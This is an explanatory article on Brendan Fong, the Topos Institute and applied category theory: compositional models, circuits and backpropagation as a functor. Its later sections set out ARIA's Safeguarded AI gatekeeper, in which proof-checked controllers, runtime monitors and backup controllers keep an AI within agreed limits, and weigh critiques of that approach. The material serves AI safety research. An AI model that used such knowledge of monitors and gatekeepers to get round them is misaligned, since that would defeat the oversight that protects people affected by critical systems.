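# Brendan Fong on applied category theory as a foundation for safeguarded AI

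## Who is Brendan Fong, and what is the Topos Institute?

Brendan Fong is a mathematician and the chief executive of the Topos Institute, a non-profit research institute with offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He studies systems made of interacting parts. His field, applied category theory, applies a very abstract branch of pure mathematics to subjects such as circuits, databases, epidemics and software. His work relates to AI safety through a proposal to test AI systems against an explicit mathematical model of, for example, a power grid before letting them run the real one. Writing such a model takes experts from several disciplines, and Fong's mathematics is about how to join the pieces they write.

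### Categories, functors and composition

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), the textbook Fong wrote with the mathematician David Spivak, illustrates the basic notions with a diagram of how to make a lemon meringue pie. The diagram has five boxes connected by wires. The wires carry ingredients, and the boxes are steps: separate the egg, make the lemon filling, make the meringue, fill the crust, and add the meringue. Each box represents the claim that a cook who has what comes in on the left can produce what goes out on the right. If all five claims are true, the diagram is a proof that the cook can turn crust, lemon, butter, sugar and egg into an unbaked pie.

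A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them, in which an arrow can be composed with any arrow that starts where it ends. Here the objects are collections of ingredients and the arrows are recipes. If one recipe produces what the next one needs, the two combine into a longer recipe. Every object must also have an arrow that does nothing, such as leaving an egg as it is, and composing this arrow with a recipe must not change the recipe. Finally, composing three recipes *f*, *g* and *h* in that order must give the same result whether *f* and *g* are combined first or *g* and *h* are.

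A functor is a translation from one category to another that respects composition. Suppose a single cook works through the steps in turn, and we label each recipe with the minutes it takes. Two recipes in succession take the sum of their times, and doing nothing takes no time. So timing is a functor from recipes to numbers, where numbers compose by addition. In symbols, a functor *F* satisfies *F*(*f* then *g*) = *F*(*f*) then *F*(*g*).

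A model or method is compositional if it computes the account of the whole from accounts of the parts and of how they are joined. Cooking times can be computed this way, but many other things people want to know cannot, and the book opens with an example. Two local authorities each hold records of who has been in contact with whom. Neither set of records contains a chain from a certain infected person to a certain vulnerable one, so each authority reports no connection. But the merged records show that a third person met the infected person in one district and the vulnerable person in the other. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects. The yes-or-no reports leave out the contacts with the third person, so no way of combining the two reports can recover the connection. Finding it requires a fuller observation that includes the third person.

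### From Oxford to MIT

Fong earned a joint first degree from the Australian National University and the National University of Singapore. According to Mozilla's *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive*, he then studied with the mathematical physicist John Baez before going to Oxford for his doctorate. Baez became one of his doctoral advisers and a close collaborator, and later joined the Topos advisory council.

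Climate change drew Fong in. In 2011 Baez had called on his blog for "green" mathematics that would do for the biosphere what older mathematics had done for physics. Fong told FreakTakes, Eric Gilliam's newsletter on how research organisations work, that Baez's Azimuth Project, an online collaboration on environmental problems, led him to graduate study.

Fong's doctoral thesis, *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016), takes up the same concern more technically. He asks why mathematics has served physics so much better than biology. Part of the answer, he suggests, is that a physicist can often study a particle in isolation, whereas a heart is part of a body and an ant is part of a colony. Hearts and ants are open systems, meaning they have an interface through which they can be joined to other systems. Fong develops a general way to represent open systems, the decorated cospan,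 and applies it to electrical circuits and control systems. In September 2016, he moved from Oxford to the University of Pennsylvania, and later to MIT, for postdoctoral work in systems engineering and mathematics.

Applied category theory has hardly affected climate modelling. Baez and others told Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, that applied category theorists have no influence there, partly because existing climate models work well enough even though their parts are loosely patched together. Rebuilding them on better principles would take years to show a benefit. Fong still has this ambition, but told FreakTakes that success on many smaller problems would have to come first.

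### The textbook

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* circulated as a free preprint in 2018, and Cambridge University Press published it in July 2019 as *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*. The preface describes imagined readers such as a motivated high-school student who has not studied calculus, a machine-learning researcher and a recently retired programmer. The book has about 240 exercises with solutions. Each chapter starts easy and gets harder, so a reader who is lost by the end of one can start afresh with the next. Each of the seven chapters pairs a practical subject with a piece of theory. The subjects are, in order, contagion, recipes, databases, collaborative design, signal processing, electrical circuits and the safety of machines.

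The database chapter illustrates the method with two tables. One lists three employees, Alan, Ruth and Kris, with the department and manager of each. The other lists two departments, Sales and IT, with the secretary of each. The plan of this database is a category whose objects are "employee" and "department" and whose arrows are "works in", "manager" and "secretary". A business rule becomes an equation between paths of arrows. For example, the rule that every department's secretary must work in that department means that following "secretary" and then "works in" from any department must lead back to that department. Sales satisfies the rule because its secretary, Alan, works in Sales.

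The data are then a functor, which assigns to each object a set (the actual employees) and to each arrow a function (who actually works where). A functor has to respect composition, so data that break a rule are not a functor on that plan. This is useful in practice when a company moves data from one database to another. Fong and Spivak report that such moves are believed to fail more than half the time. If the two plans are categories and the move follows a functor between them, one can prove beforehand that the data will satisfy every rule of the new database.

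The last chapter comes closest to Fong's later concerns. Its first section, "How can we prove our machine is safe?", considers a vehicle that must keep a safe distance from other objects. The sensor guarantees that its reading is within five centimetres of the true distance, the controller guarantees a signal within one second when the reading calls for it, and the motor guarantees a certain acceleration in response. The aim is to derive the vehicle's safety from these guarantees and the wiring, without examining the insides of the components again. According to a footnote, the chapter deals with what a machine is guaranteed to do and leaves probabilities aside.

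The book was an immediate success within the field. Baez taught a free online course from the preprint, and *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018), an introduction by the mathematician Tai-Danae Bradley, recommended it as delightful and insightful. Cambridge University Press (2019) prints endorsements from Baez and from Bob Coecke, another founder of the field, and counts 98 works that cite the book. Baez's endorsement is less independent because Fong is his former student.

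Two reviews, both titled *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* like the book itself, are more informative. Myers (2019), writing for the Mathematical Association of America, found the book clear and entertaining, and had watched an undergraduate with a background in mathematical biology learn the elements of category theory from it in a semester. He warned readers to expect tools for thinking, not "grand theorems solving open problems in other fields". (Myers, then a doctoral student, later wrote a book of his own in the Topos summer research programme.) The crystallographer Berthold Stöger (2021) praised the exercises and the accessible treatment of abstract ideas, but thought the real-world examples "at times far-fetched", caught several errors in the solutions, and judged the book probably too "fluffy" for a trained mathematician. He thought the examples make categories less frightening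 but do little to deepen anyone's understanding of chemistry. Both reviewers considered the book a good introduction to the language of category theory, but a textbook could hardly settle whether engineers and scientists gain anything by using that language.

### The journal, the school and the conference

Wolchover writes that more than 100 mathematicians have followed Baez into applied category theory, and that the field has an annual conference, an academic journal, an institute and a research programme with UK government funding. Fong has contributed to all four, though not always in a major role.

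Fong is a founding executive editor of *Compositionality*, a peer-reviewed, open-access journal for compositional ideas in science and mathematics, according to his Topos Institute page. Joshua Tan's University of Oxford page lists him as one of the six organisers of the conference Applied Category Theory 2018, which included a workshop in Leiden. The conference became annual, and Laurens's *Theory of Everything*, in the magazine *Epsiloon*, announced the ninth for July in Estonia.

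The Adjoint School is an annual research school that brings newcomers into the field. It is tied more to Fong's institute than to Fong himself. Topos staff have taught at the school, and the institute's *Community building* page lists both the school and the conference among projects that Topos helps to administer or helps students to attend.

### The Topos Institute

Spivak and Fong incorporated Topos in October 2019, after ten months of preparation. Spivak had been a research scientist at MIT and had founded a data-integration company, Conexus AI. Ilyas Khan, head of the company Cambridge Quantum Computing, joined them on the founding board as chair, along with Ed Kmett, a programmer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In *Welcome to the Topos Blog*, Fong (2021) writes that the institute's official first day was in January 2021 and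 that its purpose is to put new mathematical ideas at the service of humanity, in a world that increasingly depends on large systems such as supply chains and the internet.

Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) records $1.6 million raised, six researchers, a headquarters in Berkeley and a satellite office in Oxford. Somewhat more than half of this money came from grants and contracts, including one from the US Air Force's research office, and most of the rest came from foundations. Several of these early backers care mainly about threats to humanity's survival. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb both gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for a 2021 summit on AI safety. The interest in AI risk therefore predates the British funding by some years. Topos Institute's *So, what’s the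 plan?* (2022) lists safe AI and coordination on climate change as the kind of global problems that a mathematics of systems should help to solve once it is turned into public software.

Topos Institute's *Team* page still lists Tallinn and McCaleb as major donors, along with the quantum-computing firm Quantinuum. The grant-makers listed include ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense; the US National Science Foundation; Mozilla; and the oil company Chevron.

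In August 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded Topos $30,000 towards a research retreat. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations of severe financial mismanagement. Within about a week, Topos announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), which it lists among Fong's blog posts, that it was declining the grant and returning the money in full. Topos had received no other funding from the foundation.

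Fong is CEO and UK trustee, and he works on coordination and strategic planning. Spivak stopped directing research in 2023 to concentrate on his own programme. Topos Institute's *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023) introduces Spivak's successor, who has a doctorate in algebraic statistics from Berkeley. The Oxford office has become a separate charity, Topos Research UK, incorporated in 2024 with the American institute as its parent. Topos Institute's *Director of UK Operations* (2025), a September 2025 advertisement for the charity's first senior administrator, lists six staff, annual revenue of £500,000 and two major grants, so losing one funder would seriously harm the charity.

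In the FreakTakes interview of March 2025, Fong explained why he chose an institute over a university or a start-up. He said that nobody at a university gets credit for maintaining software and looking after its users for years. Posts and prizes go to individuals, and departments hire for breadth, so the people he most wanted to work with would never have ended up in one place. A start-up has to serve its investors, while Topos aims to make public goods and take on problems where the science itself may fail. Gilliam likened Topos to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the contractor that helped build the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet.

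The interview was friendly. Gilliam's job is to help create more organisations of this type, and Fong was using the interview to recruit, but he was frank about the drawbacks. Topos had completed or begun only ten contracts in its history, and about a third of its funding had been undirected, meaning the institute could use it as it thought best. He thought contracts kept the researchers close to people with real problems but also pulled them away from the general theory. He estimated that at least half of the money from the early DARPA contracts had paid for work Topos would have wanted to do anyway, and he was looking for a colleague who could bring that share as close as possible to 100 per cent.

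## How does his mathematics build large systems from small ones?

Fong's general theory grew out of circuit diagrams. An electrical circuit with free ends is an open system, because those ends can connect to another circuit to form a larger one. In his thesis, Fong observed that scientists understood finished diagrams of circuits and chemical reactions well, but had paid little attention to the algebra of connecting one diagram to another. He wanted that algebra to be compositional.

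### Decorated cospans

Fong worked out the method in *Decorated Cospans* (2015). For a circuit, it starts with the set *N* of nodes, the points where components meet. The sets *X* and *Y* contain the left and right terminals. One function sends each left terminal to a node, and another does the same for the right terminals. Mathematicians write this arrangement as *X* → *N* ← *Y* and call it a cospan. Each side can have any number of terminals, and for circuits "left" and "right" are only labels.

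The cospan contains no components yet. Let *F*(*N*) be the set of all possible circuits on the nodes *N*, where a circuit is a collection of resistors, each with a resistance and a node at each end. A decoration is one circuit from this set. Two decorated cospans count as the same if renaming the nodes turns one into the other.

For the method to work, *F* has to be a lax monoidal functor, which means it comes with two rules. Given any function from *N* to another set of nodes *M*, the first rule turns a circuit on *N* into a circuit on *M* by moving the ends of each resistor to wherever the function sends them, while keeping its resistance the same. The second merges a circuit on *N* and a circuit on *M* into one on *N* + *M*, the two sets of nodes placed side by side. Moving the nodes before merging must give the same circuit as moving them afterwards, and three circuits must merge into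 the same result however they are grouped. Most applications need the symmetric version, in which the order of the two circuits must not matter either. "Lax" means that merging need not be reversible. For example, a circuit on *N* + *M* with a resistor running from one half to the other can't be made by merging two separate circuits.

Now suppose a second circuit has nodes *M*, left interface *Y* and right interface *Z*, where *Y* is also the right interface of the first circuit. To join the circuits, we place their nodes side by side to form *N* + *M*. For each terminal in *Y*, we then fuse the node it marks in *N* with the node it marks in *M*. We fuse only the nodes that the shared terminals force together, and the resulting set is called the pushout. Finally, we merge the two decorations into a circuit on *N* + *M* and carry that circuit over to the pushout.

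Suppose a 2-ohm resistor has nodes *a* and *b*, and a 3-ohm resistor has nodes *c* and *d*. The shared interface has one terminal, which marks *b* in the first circuit and *c* in the second. Side by side, the two circuits have four nodes. Gluing fuses *b* and *c* into a single node *m*, which leaves *a*, *m* and *d*. The 2-ohm resistor now runs from *a* to *m* and the 3-ohm resistor from *m* to *d*. The result is two resistors in series, with *a* as the left terminal and *d* as the right.

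Circuits joined in this way are the arrows of a category whose objects are interfaces. The arrow that does nothing is a bare wire, a cospan with no resistors and a single node that is both the left and the right terminal.

### The black box

The glued diagram still shows everything inside the circuit, but an engineer using the circuit as a component cares only about what happens at its terminals. Fong defines the behaviour of an open system as the set of measurements the system allows at its terminals. For a resistor, the measurements are the potential and current at each end. The resistor allows exactly those measurements in which the current entering one end leaves at the other and the drop in potential equals the resistance times the current (Ohm's law).

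Baez and Fong (2018), in *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks*, constructed what they call the black box functor, which takes each open circuit to its behaviour. Behaviours compose too. When two circuits share a terminal, the potential there must be the same for both, and the current that leaves the first must enter the second. In the example, write *u*, *v* and *w* for the potentials at *a*, *m* and *d*, and *i* for the current:

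- the 2-ohm resistor allows readings with *u* − *v* = 2*i*;
- the 3-ohm resistor allows readings with *v* − *w* = 3*i*.

Adding the two equations removes the inner potential *v* and leaves *u* − *w* = 5*i*, which is the behaviour of a single 5-ohm resistor.

One can also start from the glued diagram. Baez and Fong use the principle of minimum power, under which the inner nodes settle at the potentials that waste the least power when the potentials at the terminals are fixed. If *a* is held at 10 volts and *d* at 0, and the middle node is at *v* volts, the resistors waste (10 − *v*)²/2 + *v*²/3 watts, which is smallest when *v* is 6. The current is then 2 amps and the resistors waste 20 watts, just as a 5-ohm resistor would. The theorem that black-boxing is a functor means that these two routes always agree, however many pieces the circuit has. It covers circuits made of resistors, inductors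 and capacitors, but not batteries, diodes or transformers.

The bare wire made the proof harder because the simplest description of a circuit, a formula for the power it uses, divides by the resistance, and a perfect wire has a resistance of zero. The power formulas therefore don't form a category, since they include no arrows that do nothing. Baez and Fong instead described each circuit by the set of readings it allows. A wire allows any readings that are the same at both ends.

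Computing behaviour part by part saves work when a design changes. An engineer who swaps the 3-ohm resistor for a 4-ohm one needs to recompute only that part and compose again. Parts with the same behaviour also become interchangeable, so a 5-ohm resistor can replace the pair inside any larger circuit without changing what happens outside. The black box discards much of the internal detail, including the potential at *m*, but unlike the yes-or-no reports in the textbook's contagion example, it keeps everything that could affect another system.

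Electrical engineers already knew all of this, since they have always added resistances in series. In *Double Categories of Open Systems*, a survey of the field, Baez (2025) similarly admits that nobody needs such an elaborate formalism for an example with three rocks and two springs. He argues that the formalism is valuable because it makes explicit how physicists intuitively combine two sets of equations, which should help people who want to prove theorems about combined systems or automate the modelling. He also gives a black box functor for systems of differential equations, but it records only steady states, in which nothing changes, and not whether a system ever reaches one or what it does on the way.

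### A flaw and its repair

Fong's general theorem about decorated cospans holds, but several published applications, including the circuit paper, did not meet its conditions. They failed the requirement that the order of merging must not matter.

Mathematicians usually place two sets side by side by tagging their elements, say with a 1 for the first set and a 2 for the second. Merging the 2-ohm circuit with the 3-ohm circuit gives the 2-ohm resistor the tag 1, while merging them in the opposite order gives it the tag 2. The drawings look the same, but the sets of resistors differ. Decorations are elements of a set, so two decorations are the same only if they are equal. These two are not equal, so the law fails. Renaming the nodes does not help, because it leaves the resistors' tags unchanged.

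An anonymous referee of a paper by Joe Moeller and Christina Vasilakopoulou noticed the problem. Kenny Courser credits the referee in his thesis, *Open Systems* (2020), and notes that the problem arises even for plain graphs, the simplest example. In *Structured Cospans* (2019), Baez and Courser worked out that a careful choice of sets restores the law about grouping three circuits, but nothing similar restores the law about order. In the resulting category, circuits can still be placed side by side, but the laws for reordering them fail. The category also has far too many arrows, because circuits that differ only in the names of their resistors count as different.

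*Structured Versus Decorated Cospans* (Baez, Courser and Vasilakopoulou, 2021) explains that the flaw arises because Fong's decorations are elements of a set, whereas many applications need objects of a category. In a category of circuits on *N*, an arrow can record that one circuit becomes another when its resistors are renamed. Merging in the two possible orders then gives two circuits with a definite renaming between them. The revised theory of decorated cospans requires only such a renaming, plus rules that keep the renamings consistent with one another.

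A simpler fix is to treat circuits that differ only in the names of their resistors as the same circuit. This restores the missing laws, but it leaves no way to refer to a particular resistor, which makes diagrams awkward to edit.

Baez and Courser's own solution, the structured cospan, uses no decorations. It has the form *L*(*X*) → *C* ← *L*(*Y*), where *C* is an entire circuit and *L* turns a set of terminals into a circuit with those nodes and no resistors. The method glues whole circuits together, so it needs no separate rule for merging decorations. For the two resistors it gives the same series circuit as before. But two circuits now count as the same if renaming their nodes and resistors together turns one into the other, which fixes the problem. The method requires a category of systems in which such gluing is always possible. Baez and Courser reworked several of the flawed applications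 this way, and Baez and colleagues later proved that the structured and revised decorated versions are equivalent under certain conditions.

According to the 2025 survey, structured cospans are usually easier to work with and more widely used in software. Fong's original version is still useful for dynamical systems, where the decoration is a rule that gives each variable's rate of change from the current values of all the variables. Such a rule has no named parts like resistors, so there is nothing to rename. Structured cospans seem unable to handle this case directly, though Baez has shown only that one approach fails. He lists the exact relation between the two theories as an open problem. He also reports that Fiadeiro and Schmitt introduced structured cospans under the same name in 2007, and that he and Courser later reinvented them without knowing it.

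The flaw affected the general laws for rearranging diagrams, and a program that rearranges diagrams automatically would depend on those laws. The answer of 5 ohms still holds because it follows from Ohm's law.

### Learning algorithms that compose

In *Backprop as Functor* (2017), Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, all then at MIT, applied the same way of thinking to machine learning. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, a trainer supplies inputs paired with desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each pair. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these adjustments in a network with many layers, working backwards from the output. The paper examines what a learning algorithm needs so that it can be joined end to end with another.

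Their answer is a structure with four parts. A learner from *A* to *B* consists of:

- a set *P* of possible parameters;
- an implementation function, which takes a parameter *p* and an input *a* and returns an output in *B*;
- an update function, which takes *p*, *a* and a desired output *b* and returns a new parameter;
- a request function, which takes the same three things and returns an element of *A*, roughly the input that would have been more helpful.

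A learner on its own does not need the request function. But suppose one learner goes from *A* to *B* and a second from *B* to *C*, and the trainer supplies an input *a* and a desired final output *c*. The second learner can train on the first one's output together with *c*. The first learner has its input but no desired output, because the trainer supplied nothing in *B*. The second learner's request function supplies that desired output.

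The theorem concerns differentiable functions whose parameters, inputs and outputs are lists of real numbers. Fix a step size ε greater than zero and a differentiable error function *e*(*x*, *y*), which compares an output *x* with a target *y*. Suppose also that for every fixed *x*, each real number is the slope of *e* in *x* for exactly one target *y*. Then gradient descent, the method of moving each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, gives a functor from these functions to learners. It keeps the function as the implementation and defines the update as

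new *p* = *p* − ε × (slope of the error in *p*).

Backpropagation gives the first learner a slope, which is how fast the final error changes as that learner's output changes. The request must be a target that would give the first learner's own error exactly that slope, and the condition on slopes ensures that exactly one such target exists. For half the squared error, ½(*x* − *y*)², the request is the input minus the slope of the error with respect to that input.

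Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by *p* and the second by *q*, with *p* = *q* = 2 and a step size of 0.1. Given an input of 3, the first layer returns 6 and the second returns 12, which is 1 above the target of 11.

We first train the layers separately. For the second layer, the slope of the error in *q* is 1 × 6 = 6, so *q* becomes 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.4. The slope in the layer's input is 1 × 2 = 2, so its request is 6 − 2 = 4. The first layer then trains on input 3, with this request of 4 as its target. Its output of 6 is 2 too high, so the slope in *p* is 2 × 3 = 6, and *p* also becomes 1.4.

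Now suppose we train the composite, which multiplies its input by *p* × *q*. The slopes in *p* and *q* are both 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, so both parameters become 1.4, as before. The theorem guarantees this agreement for networks of any size.

The theorem applies whether or not a step brings the output closer to the target, and this step moves it further away. With both parameters at 1.4, the network turns 3 into 5.88, which is much further from 11 than the earlier output of 12. A step size of 0.01 would have brought the output to about 11.29. The request also overshoots, since an intermediate value of 4 produces 8, while 5.5 would have produced exactly 11.

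Fong and colleagues conclude that one can train a network by turning the data for the whole into data for each part, and that the parts need not be layers. They say this is partly well known, since it is why backpropagation is fast. The parts also need not be ordinary pieces of a neural network, or use slopes at all, as long as each has the four components. The theorem does not quite cover cross entropy, a common error function, because its slope is undefined when an output is exactly 0 or 1. They show that the formulas still work in practice, where outputs stay strictly between those values.

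The paper gives a new description of an algorithm that engineers already used. Its definition of a learner does not require improvement with training, so a learner that never changes its parameters qualifies. The theorem does not show how a trained network treats unseen inputs or whether it is safe. The black box functor computes a finished circuit's behavior as seen from outside, whereas the functor for gradient descent computes how parameters change in a single step of training. A guarantee about the finished network would need a separate argument.

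Later work developed the two-way exchange between learners. *Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation* (2018) cites the paper and treats training as states that move forwards and losses that move backwards. Computer scientists use a similar two-way structure, the lens, to keep a database consistent with a partial view of it, and game theorists use open games, which are games with interfaces. Fong and Michael Johnson wrote about learners and lenses in 2019, and Jules Hedges wrote about learners and open games. Lenses have conditions for being well behaved. Fong and colleagues hoped that studying the link would show how to define structures that learn well, but their paper does not propose conditions for learning well.

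## Why does Fong think safe AI needs formal models of the world?

Fong's public case for safer AI concerns the world in which an AI system acts, not the inside of its neural network. He set it out in the 2025 FreakTakes interview, when Gilliam asked about the institute's work for ARIA's research programme Safeguarded AI. His example was an AI that helps to run the UK's power grid. In numbered steps, the argument is:

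1. AI systems will increasingly act in the world, including in critical systems. An AI could distribute the load on the grid and advise on new power stations, but a failure could do widespread economic damage and kill people.
2. The people responsible need to negotiate the constraints on the AI in terms they can all follow.
3. For that they need a model of the grid that is precise enough for the purpose and that people can read and check.
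4. A complex system takes models from many disciplines at once, so experts must be able to write their own parts and join them.
5. With such a model, a team can run the AI in a sandbox, a simulated setting cut off from the real grid, and check the model and the constraints with theorem provers and similar tools.

Fong concludes that a team could produce "very strong pieces of evidence (almost guarantees)" that the AI is safe enough to deploy. The conclusion holds only if the model behaves like the real grid in the respects that matter. Fong asks for an "appropriately precise" model but does not say how anyone would know they had one.

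He argued the fourth step most fully when talking about climate. An oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist both need water in their models, but the physicist cares much less about ice and much more about vapour and clouds. A single concept in one field can correspond to a network of relationships in the other. Fong wants software that tracks the translation, much as a functor in his textbook moves data between database schemas.

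Little of the interview is about controlling the AI. Fong said Topos wants to support what he calls "collective sense-making". His first example was a passenger jet, which thousands of people design while their guesses and responsibilities keep changing. Gilliam said that manufacturers keep retired engineers on retainer because nobody else remembers the reasons for old decisions. Fong agreed, and said Topos hopes to build software and working habits that would make this unnecessary.

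### Models that help people agree

The emphasis on agreement is older than the ARIA work. Topos Institute's *All models are wrong, but…* (2022) takes its title from the statistician George Box, who pointed out that even the ideal gas law is only an approximation, though close enough for precision engineering. Drawing on work on epidemics by Baez and Topos researchers, the post proposes judging a model instead by whether it helps people with different interests agree on the likely consequences of their actions. It argues that "a model can be excellent because it becomes wrong", since forecast mass deaths may never happen if the forecast leads people to change their behaviour.

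This test favours models that laypeople can follow, even if they are somewhat less precise. The epidemic researchers name populations and encounters where others would write *p* and *q*. Their diagrams are the model itself, and each expert can build and verify one part.

The power-grid argument requires a more accurate model. A forecast can change people's minds even if it later turns out to be false, but a sandbox is useful only if the AI's actions have the same consequences there as on the real grid.

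Fong has also written about the harm that his institute's work might do. Social media had damaged trust, and in *Strategies for ethically oriented pursuit of research and technology*, Arciniegas and Fong (2022) asked how Topos could avoid something similar. Technology companies use checklists and stated principles, and Stanford has a review board, but these are an awkward fit for mathematical research that has no application yet. They suggested employing someone with a mathematical background to study how theory turns into technology while the research can still be changed. They admitted that nobody had tried this. According to Topos Institute's *Research ethics*, the institute has since designed a post for a staff ethicist.

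Fong's broadest statement on AI came out of the first Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, which he co-directed in December 2023 with Shaowei Lin, the institute's director of research. Topos ran the conference with the Singapore government. The 42 delegates came from governments, universities, non-profits and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Over three days they cut 170 questions about AI down to 12 and wrote a 74-page report. For each question they had to state their assumptions, what the question meant exactly and what progress would look like.

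In Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), Fong compares this process to collaborative modelling, because the delegates wrote structured pieces while everyone could see the whole. He hopes for technologies that help people discover medicines and materials and run enterprises with more regard for everyone they affect. He fears lost jobs, entrenched bias and inequality, environmental damage, industrial accidents that kill countless people, and perhaps irreparable harm to humanity. He does not rank these harms or offer formal models as the remedy. Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) states that the 12 questions do not necessarily represent the views of the participants or organisers, so they are not a guide to Fong's opinions.

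### The 2021 summit

Topos had brought category theorists and AI safety researchers together two years before Singapore, at an online summit called Finding the Right Abstractions. The summit grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and met on six days in May 2021. Spivak organised it with two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Fong did not organise it or speak at it.

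The category theorist Joseph Hirsh attended the summit as its official recorder. He explains in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the organisers believed core ideas in AI safety, such as agency, control and human flourishing, still lacked good mathematical definitions, and that category theory might supply them. They wanted category theorists and AI safety researchers to learn how the other group thought about threats to humanity's survival, and to find joint projects.

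The 14 talks ranged widely. Critch asked how to ensure that teams on the way to an AI breakthrough have thought about the risks, and Owen Cotton-Barratt asked what structure of truth could help people build truthful AI. Garrabrant presented a way to prove from statistical data that one thing causes another, without fixing the variables in advance. Baez argued that an intelligence, like an organism, is an open system.

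Hirsh noticed that in conversations between talks, a safety researcher would say that people need to control AI, and a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. He sympathized with the category theorists, but he could see how this would frustrate someone working on an urgent problem. In most of the conversations he witnessed, nobody moved on from questioning the concepts to offering tools. He suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions were useful for AI safety.

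Before the summit, the organisers circulated a recorded conversation between Jaan Tallinn and David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, about where category theory might help with AI safety. Dalrymple later made a far more concrete proposal than anything in Hirsh's summary.

### Dalrymple's gatekeeper

On the Topos blog, davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, started from decisions such as when to switch on a power station or how to respond to a pandemic. Each calls for an estimate of

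Pr(*Q*(*x*) | *o*, do *a*),

the probability that a statement *Q* will be true of the system's future course *x*, given observations *o*, if someone takes action *a*. For the grid, *o* includes voltages and currents, *a* might be switching on a station, and *Q* might be that no line overloads. The word "do" separates acting from merely observing. Stations tend to run when demand is high, so the records may associate running stations with overloaded lines even if switching one on would prevent an overload.

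A model used to answer such questions has to handle random noise, continuous time and digital switches wired to physical machinery. It also has to handle cases where no probabilities are available, which Dalrymple and Lynch call nondeterminism. For example, it makes no sense to assign a probability to every state of a chess opponent's brain, as a forecaster can for the weather.

They accept that nobody will solve such models exactly. They want the full model to have a definite meaning so that people can check faster approximations, including machine-learned ones, against it. Today the best model of a complex system often exists only as a program, and they see little reason to trust 100,000 lines of ill-specified Python.

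That one framework can cover all of this is a conjecture, and they expected the research to occupy a large community for decades. They nevertheless called category theory the "only conceptual technology and intellectual tradition" mature and broad enough to have a chance. Fong made no such claim in the interview, where he told Gilliam that outside groups very rarely do anything that a field's experts consider groundbreaking.

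*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by ARIA's programme director, set out the plan that the programme followed until it changed course in 2025. He began with the usual ways of testing AI, in which evaluators put a finite set of questions to a system or skilled people try to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. These tests can show that a problem exists, but when they find none, they reveal little about untried inputs. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition *c* in an infinite family *C* of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most *p*.

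The plan was to build a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI act only within agreed limits. AI systems would first help experts write a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings and a specification of what counts as harm. People would audit the model, because every later step depends on it. Another AI system would then search for a proof that the AI controller keeps the risk below *p* and produce a certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to check, so nobody would need to trust the system that found the proof. Whenever verification failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over. A revision of the plan also allowed weaker evidence in the form of estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation.

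Fong wants evidence that a particular system is safe enough to use, whereas Dalrymple hoped to change the strategic situation around AI. He thought rival developers would have reason to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside such safeguards if a demonstration showed that AI used this way could earn more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would, and could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years.

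### Objections and replies

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that includes the gatekeeper. Each method has a world model, a specification and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The critics below discuss this approach and don't name Fong, but several of their objections also apply to his argument.

Even a perfect proof applies only to the model, and the model may be wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a short circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Self-driving cars likewise have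 verified components but no proof that they will not crash.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, grants that the guarantees are about a model. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50. If the model allows every course of events that can really happen, a controller that is safe in everything the model allows is also safe in reality. The model can therefore leave a great deal open, including measurements that nobody has made.

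This answers Dickson's demand for exact models and complete data, but no proof about the model can establish that *R* lies inside *M*, because that is a fact about the grid. A more cautious model also makes every proof harder, and if the model allows everything, no controller passes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship, commented on Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative.

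Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that can beat most people. Its designers trained it in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The example supports the view that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but it does not provide a guarantee because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how much the springs' behavior differs from that of real rubber.

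Ammann therefore adds a monitor, which compares incoming data with the model and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks one would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems to overlook that the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. Still, a monitor helps only if the disagreement shows up before the damage is done, so the whole approach provides only strong evidence of safety. "Guaranteed" is too strong a word for that, as Fong acknowledges by saying "almost". Dickson also accuses the approach's proponents of hoping to prove failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the goal in the 2024 paper is only a measurable limit on the risk.

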